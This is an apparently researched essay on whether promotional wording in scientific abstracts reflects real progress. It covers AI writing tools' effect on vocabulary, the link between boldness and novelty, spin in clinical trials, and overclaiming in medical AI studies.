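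All of these causes predate ChatGPT, and none depends on how fast AI is improving, so they count as rhetorical drift in the equation for the claim rate. If they change gradually, a forecaster can estimate their trend from past data and look for departures from it, but AI writing tools broke that trend.

### Measuring AI writing tools through their vocabulary

AI's effect on word choice is easy to see in a large collection of abstracts, even though nobody can reliably tell whether a single abstract was written with AI. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) adapted the method used to estimate excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. For each word in 14.4 million biomedical abstracts, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the result with the actual frequency. The share of abstracts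 containing "crucial" was 2.9 percentage points higher than expected.

During the pandemic, the excess words were almost all about subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024 they were almost all stylistic, including 319 words such as "delves" and "showcasing". Two-thirds of these were verbs and about a sixth were adjectives. A new disease or discovery brings new nouns, so this pattern points to a change in writing style. From the combined excess, Kobak and colleagues concluded that authors had used AI on at least 10% of abstracts in 2024. The published version raised that minimum to 13.5%, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* (2025).

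The real share was much higher, as Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, showed. Suppose a share *s* of abstracts involved AI. The frequency of a word is then a mixture:

observed frequency = (1 − *s*) × frequency in human text + *s* × frequency in AI-assisted text

Solving for *s* gives:

*s* = (observed − human) / (AI-assisted − human)

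A word's frequency in AI-assisted text is unknown, but it cannot exceed 1, and assuming 1 gives the lowest possible value of *s*. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Dividing the excess of 0.17 by 0.67 (1 minus 0.33) gives a minimum *s* of about 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then searched for abstracts containing any of a large set of AI-associated words. Nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one, so the assumed frequency of 1 is almost right and the minimum is a good estimate. In simulations it was within two percentage points of the true value.

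By this method, authors used AI on 9% of biomedical abstracts in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers, the December 2025 figure was 89%. The method detects AI editing as well as drafting, so these papers may not be entirely AI-written. It also assumes that human writing would have continued its earlier trends, which becomes less certain each year as people pick up AI's style or deliberately avoid it. In samples of equal length, AI use was about twice as common in abstracts as in methods sections. Most counts of promotional words rely on abstracts.

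### Promotional words after 2022

Several AI-associated words are also on the NIH list of promotional adjectives. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from MDPI, a large publisher that covers most of science. The table shows the share of articles that contain each of seven such adjectives.

| Adjective | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
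|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crucial | 29.8% | 30.0% | 41.7% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| comprehensive | 21.3% | 22.9% | 31.3% | 46.0% | 55.9% |
| robust | 16.7% | 16.0% | 19.3% | 28.6% | 41.8% |
| innovative | 9.6% | 9.4% | 12.6% | 19.1% | 20.7% |
| pivotal | 5.2% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| transformative | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| groundbreaking | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

Five of the seven terms became slightly less common between 2021 and 2022, but all seven then at least doubled in frequency by 2025. Thelwall and Kousha chose their terms because earlier work or chatbots had linked them to AI, so the rest of the NIH list probably grew less. Even so, slow causes such as competition or funders' wording do not easily explain a sudden rise after a flat year.

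The timing is similar in preprints. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analysed almost 640,000 abstracts from AI, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. For each feature of the writing, they fitted a linear trend whose level and slope could change in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. When they also tried earlier break dates for 20 combinations of feature and field, November 2022 gave the largest change of slope in 19 of them.

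The clearest change was in the word "across", which isn't promotional. Growth in its use accelerated in all four fields, most of all in AI. A breakthrough might lead authors to write "unprecedented" more often, but not "across", so the writing style itself must have changed. AI tools are the obvious explanation, but Hubarava and Ineichen caution that timing cannot prove it, since translation software and editorial practices also changed.

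Writing tools may also make claims sound firmer without adding praise. In the machine-learning and language-processing abstracts of *SciZoom* (2026), cautious words such as "may" and "possibly" became 22.8% less common after the tools arrived. Assertive verbs such as "achieve" and "outperform" stayed almost unchanged at about 9.3 per 1,000 words. These verbs are closer to reporting results than "crucial" or "pivotal" are. Their flat rate could mean that progress was steady, or that the pace of progress doesn't affect how often they are used.

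The link between AI tools and promotional language also appears within single fields. The 30% gap in promotional words that Cunningham and colleagues found between abstracts with the most and the fewest AI-typical words equals 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations, depending on the field. However, the two word lists overlap, and the comparison also has a selection problem. Authors outside the English-speaking countries already used more positive words before 2015, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that these authors used AI on 72% of their papers in 2025, compared with 37% for authors in mainly English-speaking countries. Some AI-assisted abstracts would therefore have been bolder even without AI.

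If AI use does add 30% to an abstract's promotional words, and authors used AI on 31% of abstracts in 2024, the tools raised the average by roughly 9% (0.31 × 30%). The increase at NeurIPS between 2015 and 2024 was 54%. Machine-learning researchers probably adopted the tools faster than biomedical researchers, but even if all of them had used AI in 2024, the tools would have added only 30%. On these assumptions, a substantial part of the increase had other causes.

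With AI use at 68% of abstracts, however, the same calculation gives a rise of about 20% in the three years to the end of 2025. That is more than 6% a year, faster than the whole increase at NeurIPS over the previous decade.

### How better AI raises the count by itself

Since late 2022, an improvement in AI can affect a forecaster's data in two ways. The better model scores higher on benchmarks, which raises the capability index. More authors also use it to polish their English, and it adds words like "crucial" and "comprehensive" to their papers, which may be on subjects outside AI, such as soil or knee surgery. The claim rate then rises together with the index, although nobody has reported any progress.

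Statisticians call this confounding, where a common cause moves two quantities that do not depend on each other. In the equation for the claim rate, rhetorical drift used to be roughly unrelated to the rate of progress, but now partly depends on it. A forecaster who estimates *b* from data after 2022 will attribute this part of the drift to *b*, and may find a convincing link even if authors' claims contain no information about progress.

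The usual corrections for AI-assisted writing work poorly. Comparing year-to-year changes removes trends that two series share, but authors may adopt models fastest in the same years that the models improve most. Subtracting the rise in promotional words in other fields removes too little, because computer scientists adopted the tools faster. A forecaster could try to measure AI use separately, through neutral words that the tools favor, such as "across", and adjust for it. That adjustment would need constant revision, because the tools' vocabulary keeps changing.

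The rise in promotional words after 2022 is a sign of better AI only in the narrow sense that it shows models had become good enough to write abstracts. Anyone could learn that by trying a model, and the method of Holzwarth and colleagues measures the spread of these tools far better than a count of promotional words does.

The connection is also unlikely to last. Once nearly all authors use AI, further adoption cannot raise the count, even if the models improve. The count can even fall as models improve, if developers change a model's style or authors learn to avoid the words it overuses. Of the 80 terms that Thelwall and Kousha followed, 30 became less common in 2025, including "groundbreaking", while "robust" rose from 28.6% to 41.8% of articles. AI capability did not fall that year, and nothing in the results of ordinary science explains the jump in "robust".

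Ending the series in 2022 avoids the problem, because authors had no widely available chatbot before then. But it leaves seven yearly changes in the NeurIPS data instead of nine, and it discards the years when AI writing, AI research and AI itself changed most.

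## Whether papers with bolder language are more novel

Authors who write at the same time face similar fashions and have similar software, so comparing their papers avoids much of the trouble with comparing different years. If the bolder papers are also more novel, promotional words contain some information about the research, and *b* in the equation for the claim rate is probably above zero. The best evidence that bolder language goes with novelty comes from grant applications.

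### Funded and unfunded grant applications

Peng and colleagues obtained the full text of 2,649 applications to the NIH, 561 to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 13,520 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. These included rejected applications, which funders usually keep confidential, so most earlier studies had only successful ones. The researchers calculated what percentage of the words in each application were on the NIH list of 139 adjectives. The median was about 1%.

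At the foundation, an application with one percentage point more promotional words had about 46% higher odds of funding, after adjusting for 13 other characteristics such as the applicant's age, publications and earlier grants. It also scored 1.4 points higher on a measure of innovativeness, or 17.5% of the median. Funded applications with more promotional words led to papers in journals with higher impact factors. On this evidence, applicants with unusual ideas describe them more boldly, as the tracking view predicts.

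The impact factor is a weak part of this case. It is the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles, so it describes the journal, not the paper. Peng and colleagues used it because many of the papers were too new to have gathered citations. A high impact factor shows that the applicants later convinced editors, who may respond to promotional language just as funders do. Citation counts have a similar problem, because bold wording may itself attract citations. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* covers 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, where one more percentage point of promotional words was associated with 9 to 14% more citations a year.

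Funding isn't evidence of novelty either, at least as the innovativeness score measures it. Promotional words predicted which applications the foundation funded, but the score did not. The case for the tracking view therefore depends on the direct link between promotional words and the score. Peng and colleagues could calculate the score for the 11,550 foundation applications with usable reference lists.

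### Measuring novelty from a list of references

The score uses a method from Uzzi, Mukerjee and colleagues (2013), who applied it to 17.9 million papers. It assumes that new ideas combine existing knowledge in unusual ways, and that a document's references show what its authors combined. The calculation has five steps:

1. List the journals that the document cites and form every possible pair.
2. Count how often published papers cite each pair of journals together.
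3. Shuffle the citations among papers at random, keeping the number of references in each paper and their dates, and count again. Many repetitions give the count expected by chance and its standard deviation.
4. Calculate a z-score for each pair, which is the observed count minus the expected count, divided by the standard deviation.
5. Summarise the document's z-scores in one number and reverse its sign, so that a higher score means more novelty.

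Suppose papers cite a robotics journal and a bird journal together 40 times, while chance would produce an average of 100 such pairs with a standard deviation of 15. The z-score is (40 − 100) / 15 = −4, so the pair is unusual. Two robotics journals that papers cite together 400 times would have a z-score of +20 if the expected count and standard deviation were the same.

Researchers carry out the last step differently. Peng and colleagues took the median of an application's negative z-scores. Yang and Zhang, in their study of *Nature Communications*, took the tenth percentile of all the z-scores, the value that a tenth of a paper's pairs fall below. Scores from the two studies are therefore on different scales.

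The method agrees only loosely with expert judgement. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) compared it with labels that experts had given to biomedical papers on a recommendation service. A paper that scored one standard deviation higher received about 7.5% more "new finding" labels. A rival score, which counts pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, mostly failed the same test. Bornmann and a co-author had also interviewed researchers who had written landmark papers in their own field. These researchers said their ideas came more from practical problems and talks with colleagues than from the literature they cited. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched expert opinion more closely by measuring how far apart a paper's subject headings are.

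Pairs of journals probably reveal less about AI papers, which mostly cite a few large conferences and preprints. Novelty in this sense also differs from capability. A team that trains a familiar kind of model with ten times the computing power may advance capability a great deal and still cite the usual papers. Even in science as a whole, Uzzi and colleagues found that the highest-impact papers combined mostly conventional references with a few unusual ones.

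### The size of the link

A difference of one percentage point in the share of promotional words is very large. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that promotional words averaged about 1% of the text in a similar set of medical applications, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, so one percentage point is 2.5 standard deviations. An application one standard deviation bolder than average would score only about 0.6 points higher on innovativeness, while applications typically differ from the median score by about six points.

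The published figures also imply a correlation of roughly 0.05, which is very weak, though statistically convincing because the sample is large. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.4 points runs from 0.9 to 1.9, so the standard error is about 0.255. This puts the estimate 5.5 standard errors from zero, and dividing 5.5 by the square root of 11,550 gives the correlation.

Yang and Zhang found almost the same in published papers. Novelty had a correlation of 0.052 with the share of the introduction that promoted the work, and of 0.023 with the share of promotional words. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, here about 0.3% for the promotional text and 0.05% for the promotional words. The two studies' numbers agree well, even though Peng and colleagues call promotional language a strong predictor of innovativeness.

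Bold language would help a reader very little in finding novel papers. If boldness and novelty each followed a bell curve across 1,000 papers and had a correlation of 0.05, about 12 of the 100 boldest papers would be among the 100 most novel, compared with about 10 if the reader chose 100 papers at random.

A poor measure of novelty hides part of the true link between novelty and boldness, as an advocate of the tracking view could point out. Suppose the reference-based score had a correlation of only 0.3 (an invented figure) with true novelty, and its errors were unrelated to promotion. The correlation between boldness and true novelty would then be about 0.17 (0.05 / 0.3), which would still leave 97% of the variation in boldness unexplained.

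The share of promotional words in grant applications varies more with the applicant's age and the amount requested than with whether the application is funded. Qiu and colleagues found that promotional words made up about 1.2% of the text for the youngest applicants to the foundation and 0.8% for the oldest. Applicants who asked for the largest sums used 1.1%, against 0.9% for the smallest. Funded and unfunded applications differed by only 0.04 percentage points at both the foundation and the NIH, which is about one word in an average foundation application of 2,800 words. The language of a field that takes in many young researchers could therefore become bolder even if the field's ideas stayed the same.

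### How reviewers respond to promotion

A weak average link between bold language and novelty could still be useful if reviewers punished empty promotion, because authors would then learn to save bold words for novel work. Yang and Zhang tested part of this idea by dividing about 11,100 papers into three equal groups by novelty. Within each group, they checked whether stronger promotion went with better reviews of a paper's novelty. It did in the most novel third, but they found no significant link in the other two.

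The paper's conclusion goes further, claiming that excessive promotion "backfires" for less novel papers and lowers their ratings, but the regression results do not support this. In the least novel third of papers, the estimated effects of promotion are slightly positive, though too small to distinguish from zero. Promotion seems not to help these papers, but the results don't show that it hurts them.

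The benefit for the most novel papers is also uncertain because of how the study scored reviews. It gave each sentence about novelty two points if it contained a word of praise, minus one if it contained criticism, and one otherwise, then added up the points. A review with three neutral sentences about novelty therefore scores higher than a review with one enthusiastic sentence. Heavy promotion may simply lead reviewers to write more about a paper's novelty. Even in the most novel third of papers, promotion, field, year and number of authors together explained only about 1.3% of the variation in scores.

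All the papers in this study had passed peer review at a selective journal, which could distort the link between promotion and novelty. If editors accept papers that are either very novel or very well promoted, the accepted papers with little novelty would all be well promoted. This would push the correlation down and could hide a stronger link among all submissions. Editors might instead reject papers that promise more than they deliver, which would push the correlation up. However, the grant data include rejected applications and imply about the same correlation, so selection is probably not the main reason the link is weak.

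### A reversal in AI-assisted papers

Most of this evidence comes from before authors had chatbots. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how AI changes the relationship between writing style and quality. They collected 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024 and estimated from the words in each abstract whether AI had helped write it. For about 264,000 manuscripts written since 2023, they compared style with a rough measure of quality, which for preprints was whether the work had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

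Longer words and sentences went with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance in AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues report the same reversal for promotional language, although they tested it only as an additional check on their main result about complexity. They also studied 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, using data that included reviewers' scores for rejected papers. Complex writing again went with higher scores in human-written papers and lower scores in AI-assisted ones.

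Their explanation is that polished, complex prose used to take effort and command of the subject, so it was a rough sign of careful work. With AI, such prose takes almost no effort, and authors can add it to a weak paper as easily as to a strong one. That explains why the positive link would disappear. For the link to turn negative, authors with weaker results probably have to rely on AI more, and the study cannot rule this out because it did not control who used the tools.

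Other studies suggest that the reversal may not be permanent. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) finds that AI-assisted papers receive lower review scores on average, but that reviewers who use AI are more generous, scoring human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers do and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. As more reviewers use AI, the apparent quality gap may shrink for reasons unrelated to the papers. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI assistance is not simply a mark of poorer scholarship.

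A forecaster has to worry about the sign of *b* as well as its size. Suppose promotional words are associated with better papers among human-written work and, equally strongly, with worse papers among AI-assisted work. The two effects would cancel when half of all papers were AI-assisted, and the sign would flip beyond that. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that biomedical abstracts had passed that point by the end of 2025. Publication is only a proxy for quality, which is not the same as novelty, but a value of *b* estimated from older papers may no longer apply even roughly.

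### Bolder applications for more familiar ideas

AI may also change the ideas researchers propose. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied about 5,700 confidential applications to the NIH and NSF from two American universities, along with 131,000 public awards. For each abstract, they estimated how much AI had contributed to it and how much its content differed from projects the same agency had funded the year before. They compared each abstract only with others by the same investigator, so differences in talent or usual style cannot explain the results.

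When investigators used more AI, their projects were closer to what the agency had already funded. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use lowered an award's distinctiveness rank by about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH. Having AI rewrite abstracts from 2021 barely changed their distinctiveness, which suggests that the projects themselves, and not only their wording, had become more conventional.

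The same increase in AI use was associated with about a four-percentage-point higher chance of NIH funding, but with no significant difference at the NSF. NIH awards with more AI use also led to about 5% more papers, but not to significantly more highly cited ones. In Northwestern University's August 2026 announcement of the study, *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian speculates that NIH reviewers may favour safe, practical projects and that AI helps applicants fit the expected template.

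AI tools also add promotional words, so the language of applications could become bolder while their ideas become more familiar. Qian and colleagues did not test this combination directly, but their results show how it could arise across a whole funding system. They also caution that investigators may choose to use AI for projects that were conventional from the start.

### New rules at STOC

Some organisers have stopped relying on the written paper alone. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI, which now lets people solve important open problems and write up the results without understanding the problem or the field. Authors may submit at most five papers, under their own names, and the submissions are public. Under the call for papers, they may use AI but must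 disclose any substantial use.

Each submission also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Explaining a proof on camera still takes the kind of effort that writing a polished paper used to require.

The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, after about 800 in each of the two previous years, and STOC's public list contains 1,665. The committee's explanation of the rules is far better evidence of AI progress than the adjectives in those papers, because it describes what AI can now do. Theorists often state even a strong result plainly. The submission title "Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias in Polynomial Time", for example, contains no promotional words to count. The rules will also make later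 counts harder to interpret. If STOC abstracts become more restrained in 2027, the reason may be that every submission is now public and names its authors.

### From single papers to yearly averages

A yearly average could still be useful even if the correlation across papers is 0.05. Much of what makes one paper bolder than another, such as the author's temperament, varies from paper to paper and cancels out in an average of thousands. But drift remains in the average because it moves all the papers in the same direction.

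Suppose AI papers contain an average of 100 promotional words per 10,000, with a standard deviation of 40, as in the grant applications. With a correlation of 0.05, a paper one standard deviation more novel than average would contain, on average, two more promotional words per 10,000 (0.05 × 40). If every paper in the field became one standard deviation more novel, the typical paper would be more novel than 84% of earlier papers. This large change in novelty would raise the average number of promotional words only from 100 to 102 per 10,000.

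With 5,000 papers a year, the sampling error of the average is about 0.6 words (40 / √5,000), so a researcher could probably detect the rise. But drift of 2% a year, the growth rate of promotional words in NIH applications, would also add two words, and drift of almost 5%, as at NeurIPS, would add five. The table shows three invented histories of the same field.

| What happens each year | Effect of novelty | Drift | Average in years 1 to 4 |
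|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty stays the same | 0 | +2 | 100, 102, 104, 106 |
| Novelty rises by one standard deviation | +2 | 0 | 100, 102, 104, 106 |
| Novelty falls by half a standard deviation | −1 | +3 | 100, 102, 104, 106 |

Novelty stays flat in one history, rises sharply in another and falls in the third, but all three have the same yearly averages for bold language and the same correlation of 0.05 among papers from any one year. A forecaster can tell them apart only with a separate, very accurate estimate of drift. An error of one word per 10,000 in the yearly drift changes the estimated yearly gain in novelty by half a standard deviation.

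Studies of individual papers cannot provide that estimate. Peng and colleagues adjusted for the year of each application, so they in effect compared each one only with others from the same year. This is the right way to find out whether bolder applications are more novel, but it removes every change between years, including any real progress. Qian and colleagues ranked distinctiveness within each year, so its average cannot change from year to year.

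The link between novelty and bold language in individual papers may not hold for a whole field over time. Authors promote their work partly to stand out from competitors. If every paper became more novel, no author would stand out more than before, so none would have a new reason to write more boldly. The average claim rate could then stay flat during rapid progress, even if the more novel papers in each year were still slightly bolder than the rest.

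## How often claims go beyond the results

Word counts and novelty scores do not show whether a paper's conclusions match its data. Medical researchers have checked this by hand for many clinical trials, where readers can find out what the authors set out to show.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison, such as an older drug. Before seeing any results, they name a primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked. If chance could easily have produced the difference between the groups in this outcome, the result is statistically non-significant and the trial has not shown a benefit. Readers can therefore spot spin by comparing the paper's conclusion with the result for the primary outcome.

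### Several forms of spin in one cancer trial

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, reproduce, with drug names masked, the abstract of a breast-cancer trial of 400 patients. The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. Progression was 8% less frequent over time with treatment A than with treatment B, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 26% less to 14% more frequent. The trial therefore could not show which treatment was better. The trial team nevertheless concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" and that the results slightly favoured it.

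That conclusion is a claim of equivalence, but the trial only failed to find a difference. To show that two treatments are about equally good, researchers must decide in advance how much worse the new one may be and run a trial large enough to rule out a larger difference. If the limit here had been 10% (an invented figure), the trial would not have shown equivalence, because its data were consistent with progression being 14% more frequent.

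The abstract also emphasized a secondary outcome, the duration of patients' response, which was significantly better with treatment A. Switching to secondary outcomes is a common form of spin because a trial usually has many of them. If a trial has 20 unrelated outcomes and the treatment has no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the usual 5% level is 64%.

Yun and colleagues print a second version of the abstract, without spin. It adds two results the original left out, the time until treatment failed and the share of patients who died, neither of which favoured treatment A. It concludes that treatment A was not more effective than treatment B. The word "effective" appears in both conclusions, so counting words would hardly distinguish them.

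In studies that do not assign patients at random, spin typically takes the form of causal wording. Authors write that "X increases Y" when they know only that X and Y occur together. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reports that 53% of a sample of 128 abstracts of non-randomised studies used causal language.

Spin involves promotional words more often in some collections of papers than in others. Boutron and colleagues removed the spin from 30 abstracts of cancer trials for an experiment. According to PLOS Blogs' *Bad and Good(-ish) News on the Abstract Spin Cycle*, they had to delete "linguistic spin", such as "excellent" results or "encouraging" outcomes, from only six of the abstracts. But in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a study of trials in a blood cancer, 20 of the 25 papers with spin used optimistic language. A search for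 favourable words could therefore find most of the papers with spin in one collection and miss most of them in another.

### How common spin is

In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Boutron and colleagues developed the method that many later audits adopted. They examined 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clear primary outcome and a non-significant result. Two readers then assessed each of the 72 with a standard form.

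Spin was more common where authors interpreted their data than where they reported them. It appeared in 18% of the titles, 38% of the abstracts' results sections and 58% of the abstracts' conclusions. In the main texts, it appeared in 29% of results sections and 50% of conclusions. In almost a quarter of the papers, the abstract's conclusion discussed only how effective the treatment was.

Later audits found similar rates. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates of 47 to 71%, depending on the field, for abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. The myeloma study found a lower rate, 35%.

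These percentages describe failed trials, so the rate across all trials is much lower. *Balancing the Positives and Negatives* (Vipler, Arnet and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,600 randomised trials from five leading medical journals and classed 31% as negative. If 60% of those had spin in their abstracts, negative trials with spin would make up about 19% of all trials. Researchers can also exaggerate the results of successful trials, for example by playing down side effects, so the overall rate could be higher than 19%.

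The review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* combined 35 reports and compared different types of study. The table gives the median share of papers with spin, followed by the lowest and highest shares in brackets.

| Type of study | Abstracts | Main texts |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials with a non-significant primary outcome | 61% (40–68%) | 60% (36–71%) |
| Non-randomised trials | 65% (46–84%) | 84% (82–86%) |
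| Observational studies | 31% (24–39%) | 86% (one figure) |
| Studies of how accurately a test diagnoses disease | no data | 44% (31–57%) |
| Systematic reviews and meta-analyses | no data | 26% (24–28%) |

Each entry in the table is based on at most five measurements, and the definition of spin differs between rows. For observational studies, it often means causal wording, which is unrelated to a failed primary outcome. The table therefore supports only a loose conclusion that spin is common in every type of study and probably worse in studies with weaker designs.

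The rate also varies by journal, as it does for promotional words. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, an audit of 66 allergy and immunology trials with non-significant outcomes, found spin in 10 of 12 papers from *Frontiers in Immunology* but in fewer than half of the papers from two other journals.

Publicly registering the primary outcome before a trial begins makes spin easier to detect but does not reliably prevent it. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* examined 78 acupuncture trials with non-significant results. The abstract's conclusion contained spin in 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance (48%) and in 17 of the 26 unregistered ones (65%). With so few trials, chance could explain the difference.

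### Effects on doctors and language models

Boutron and colleagues also tested whether spin changes readers' judgement. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a cancer abstract either with its original spin or rewritten without it. Those who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They rated the trial as slightly less rigorous, so they may have noticed that something was wrong. According to PLOS Blogs, the participants had published trials themselves and were not average clinicians. The blog also describes a smaller experiment with physiotherapists in India, in which spin again affected readers' views.

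Yun and colleagues gave the same 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 language models and asked them the same question. The models rated the treatment an average of 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, almost five times the difference among clinicians. Part of this gap may arise because the abstracts rewritten without spin state outright that the treatment was not more effective. The models may have accepted each abstract's conclusion, which is also how a model would go wrong in a large automated search.

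When Yun and colleagues asked models directly whether an abstract contained spin, the average model was right 67% of the time and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 97%. Yet even the models that were right more than 80% of the time were more easily misled by spin than the clinicians were. The models also carried spin over into the plain-language summaries they wrote.

Telling the models which abstracts contained spin reduced the difference from 3.38 to 1.94 points, and asking them to check for spin before rating the treatment reduced it to 1.14. Yun and colleagues repeated the test with 150 abstracts from other medical fields, using GPT-4o to write the versions without spin. The initial difference was smaller, at 1.99 points, and checking for spin first helped less. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so the exact figures are out of date.

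A forecaster who uses a language model instead of a word list could still have this problem. If the model rates the importance of each advance from thousands of AI abstracts, its ratings will partly measure how favourably authors present their work. More spin would then look like faster progress, even if the model ignored every promotional adjective.

Reading whole papers should reduce the problem. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of each article. Authors generally stated their main claim more firmly in the abstract and conclusions than in the discussion, except in the social sciences and humanities. *Less is More* (2026) notes that researchers commonly treat authors' abstracts as the ideal summaries for summarising programs to imitate, so these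 programs may learn to exaggerate too.

Language models are more useful for finding spin. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model labelled 44.6% of 663 abstracts as containing possible or probable spin. On abstracts with known answers, it had found every case of spin but wrongly flagged 9% of the abstracts without it. Correcting for these false positives with the Rogan–Gladen formula lowers the estimated rate of spin to about 39%.

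Spin was less common in the newer psychiatric abstracts. The study also cites earlier work that found spin had risen in trials of endometriosis treatments and fallen modestly in reviews of melanoma research. Promotional words, however, have become much more common across biomedicine. Promotional language can therefore increase without more conclusions contradicting the data, so a forecaster cannot use one to estimate the other.

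### Claims that AI matches doctors

Within AI research, auditors have examined claims most closely in medical AI. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI with expert clinicians at diagnosing disease from medical images. Sixty-one of the abstracts stated that the AI was at least as good as the clinicians, and only two stated that it was not superior.

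The evidence behind these claims was often weak. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or analysis could have distorted the results. Only nine studies were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the comparison before collecting the patients' data. Half of the studies used four experts or fewer. With so few experts, it is hard to tell whether the AI and the clinicians performed equally well or the study simply failed to detect a difference. This matters because 25 abstracts described the two as comparable.

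Authors rarely mentioned these limits where most readers would see them. Twenty-three abstracts claimed that AI was superior, and none added that the finding needed a prospective trial. Seven papers stated that doctors could already use the program, although researchers had tested only two of the seven programs prospectively in a real clinic.

A claim can be true even if the study behind it has a high risk of bias. Randomised trials are a better test, but Nagendran and colleagues found only two with published results. One tested a program that diagnoses cataracts in children and recommends treatment. The table compares the program's accuracy in that trial with its accuracy in an earlier, non-randomised test.

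| Task | AI, earlier test | AI, randomised trial | Senior doctors, randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Treatment recommendation | 93% | 71% | 97% |

The other trial, of a program that alerts doctors to growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy, had a better outcome. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients with the program's help and in 20% without it. Because one program performed far worse in its trial and the other provided a real benefit, a forecaster cannot simply discount every claim by the same amount.

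Studies of prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease, show a similar gap between claims and evidence. A systematic review of 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019 found 21 abstracts that recommended a model for everyday medical practice. For 20 of these models, the researchers had not tested the model on patients from outside the data used to develop it. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, examined this problem in cancer research, where nobody had yet evaluated spin in such studies.

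A newer audit, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), found that more than 80% of papers introducing a new method claimed that it outperformed existing ones. For each comparison, the researchers used the published scores and an estimate of how often the two models succeed or fail on the same images to calculate the probability that the claimed winner was not really better.

The probability that a claim was false exceeded 5% in 86% of papers on classification, where a program assigns an image to a category, and in 53% of papers on segmentation, where it outlines a structure such as a tumour. Most of these claims could still be true. If every classification claim had a 10% chance of being false, all of them would exceed the threshold, but about nine in ten would be true. The audit shows that authors often claimed one method was better before they had enough evidence. Such weak comparisons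 are also common on AI benchmarks outside medicine.

### What became of 101 promising discoveries

Spin audits compare a claim with the data in the same paper, so they cannot show whether a promise about the future comes true, which matters more to a forecaster. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis tested such promises in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). They identified 101 articles, published between 1979 and 1983 in six major basic-science journals, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and traced what had happened to each by October 2002.

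| Stage reached by October 2002 | Number of the 101 findings | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 70% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 26% |
| Extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 | 20% |

Most of the discoveries that dropped out did so before any randomised trial. A discovery that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to do so later. Of the 27 that reached a randomised trial, most had at least one favourable trial, but such trials seldom led to a licence.

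A correct finding can still fail in practice because the treatment is toxic or expensive, or because a better one arrives first, so these numbers do not show that 100 of the 101 discoveries were false. Clinical testing also happened about eight times faster when an author worked in industry (95% confidence interval 3 to 19), perhaps because companies invest in the findings they consider most useful, or because only companies can pay for trials.

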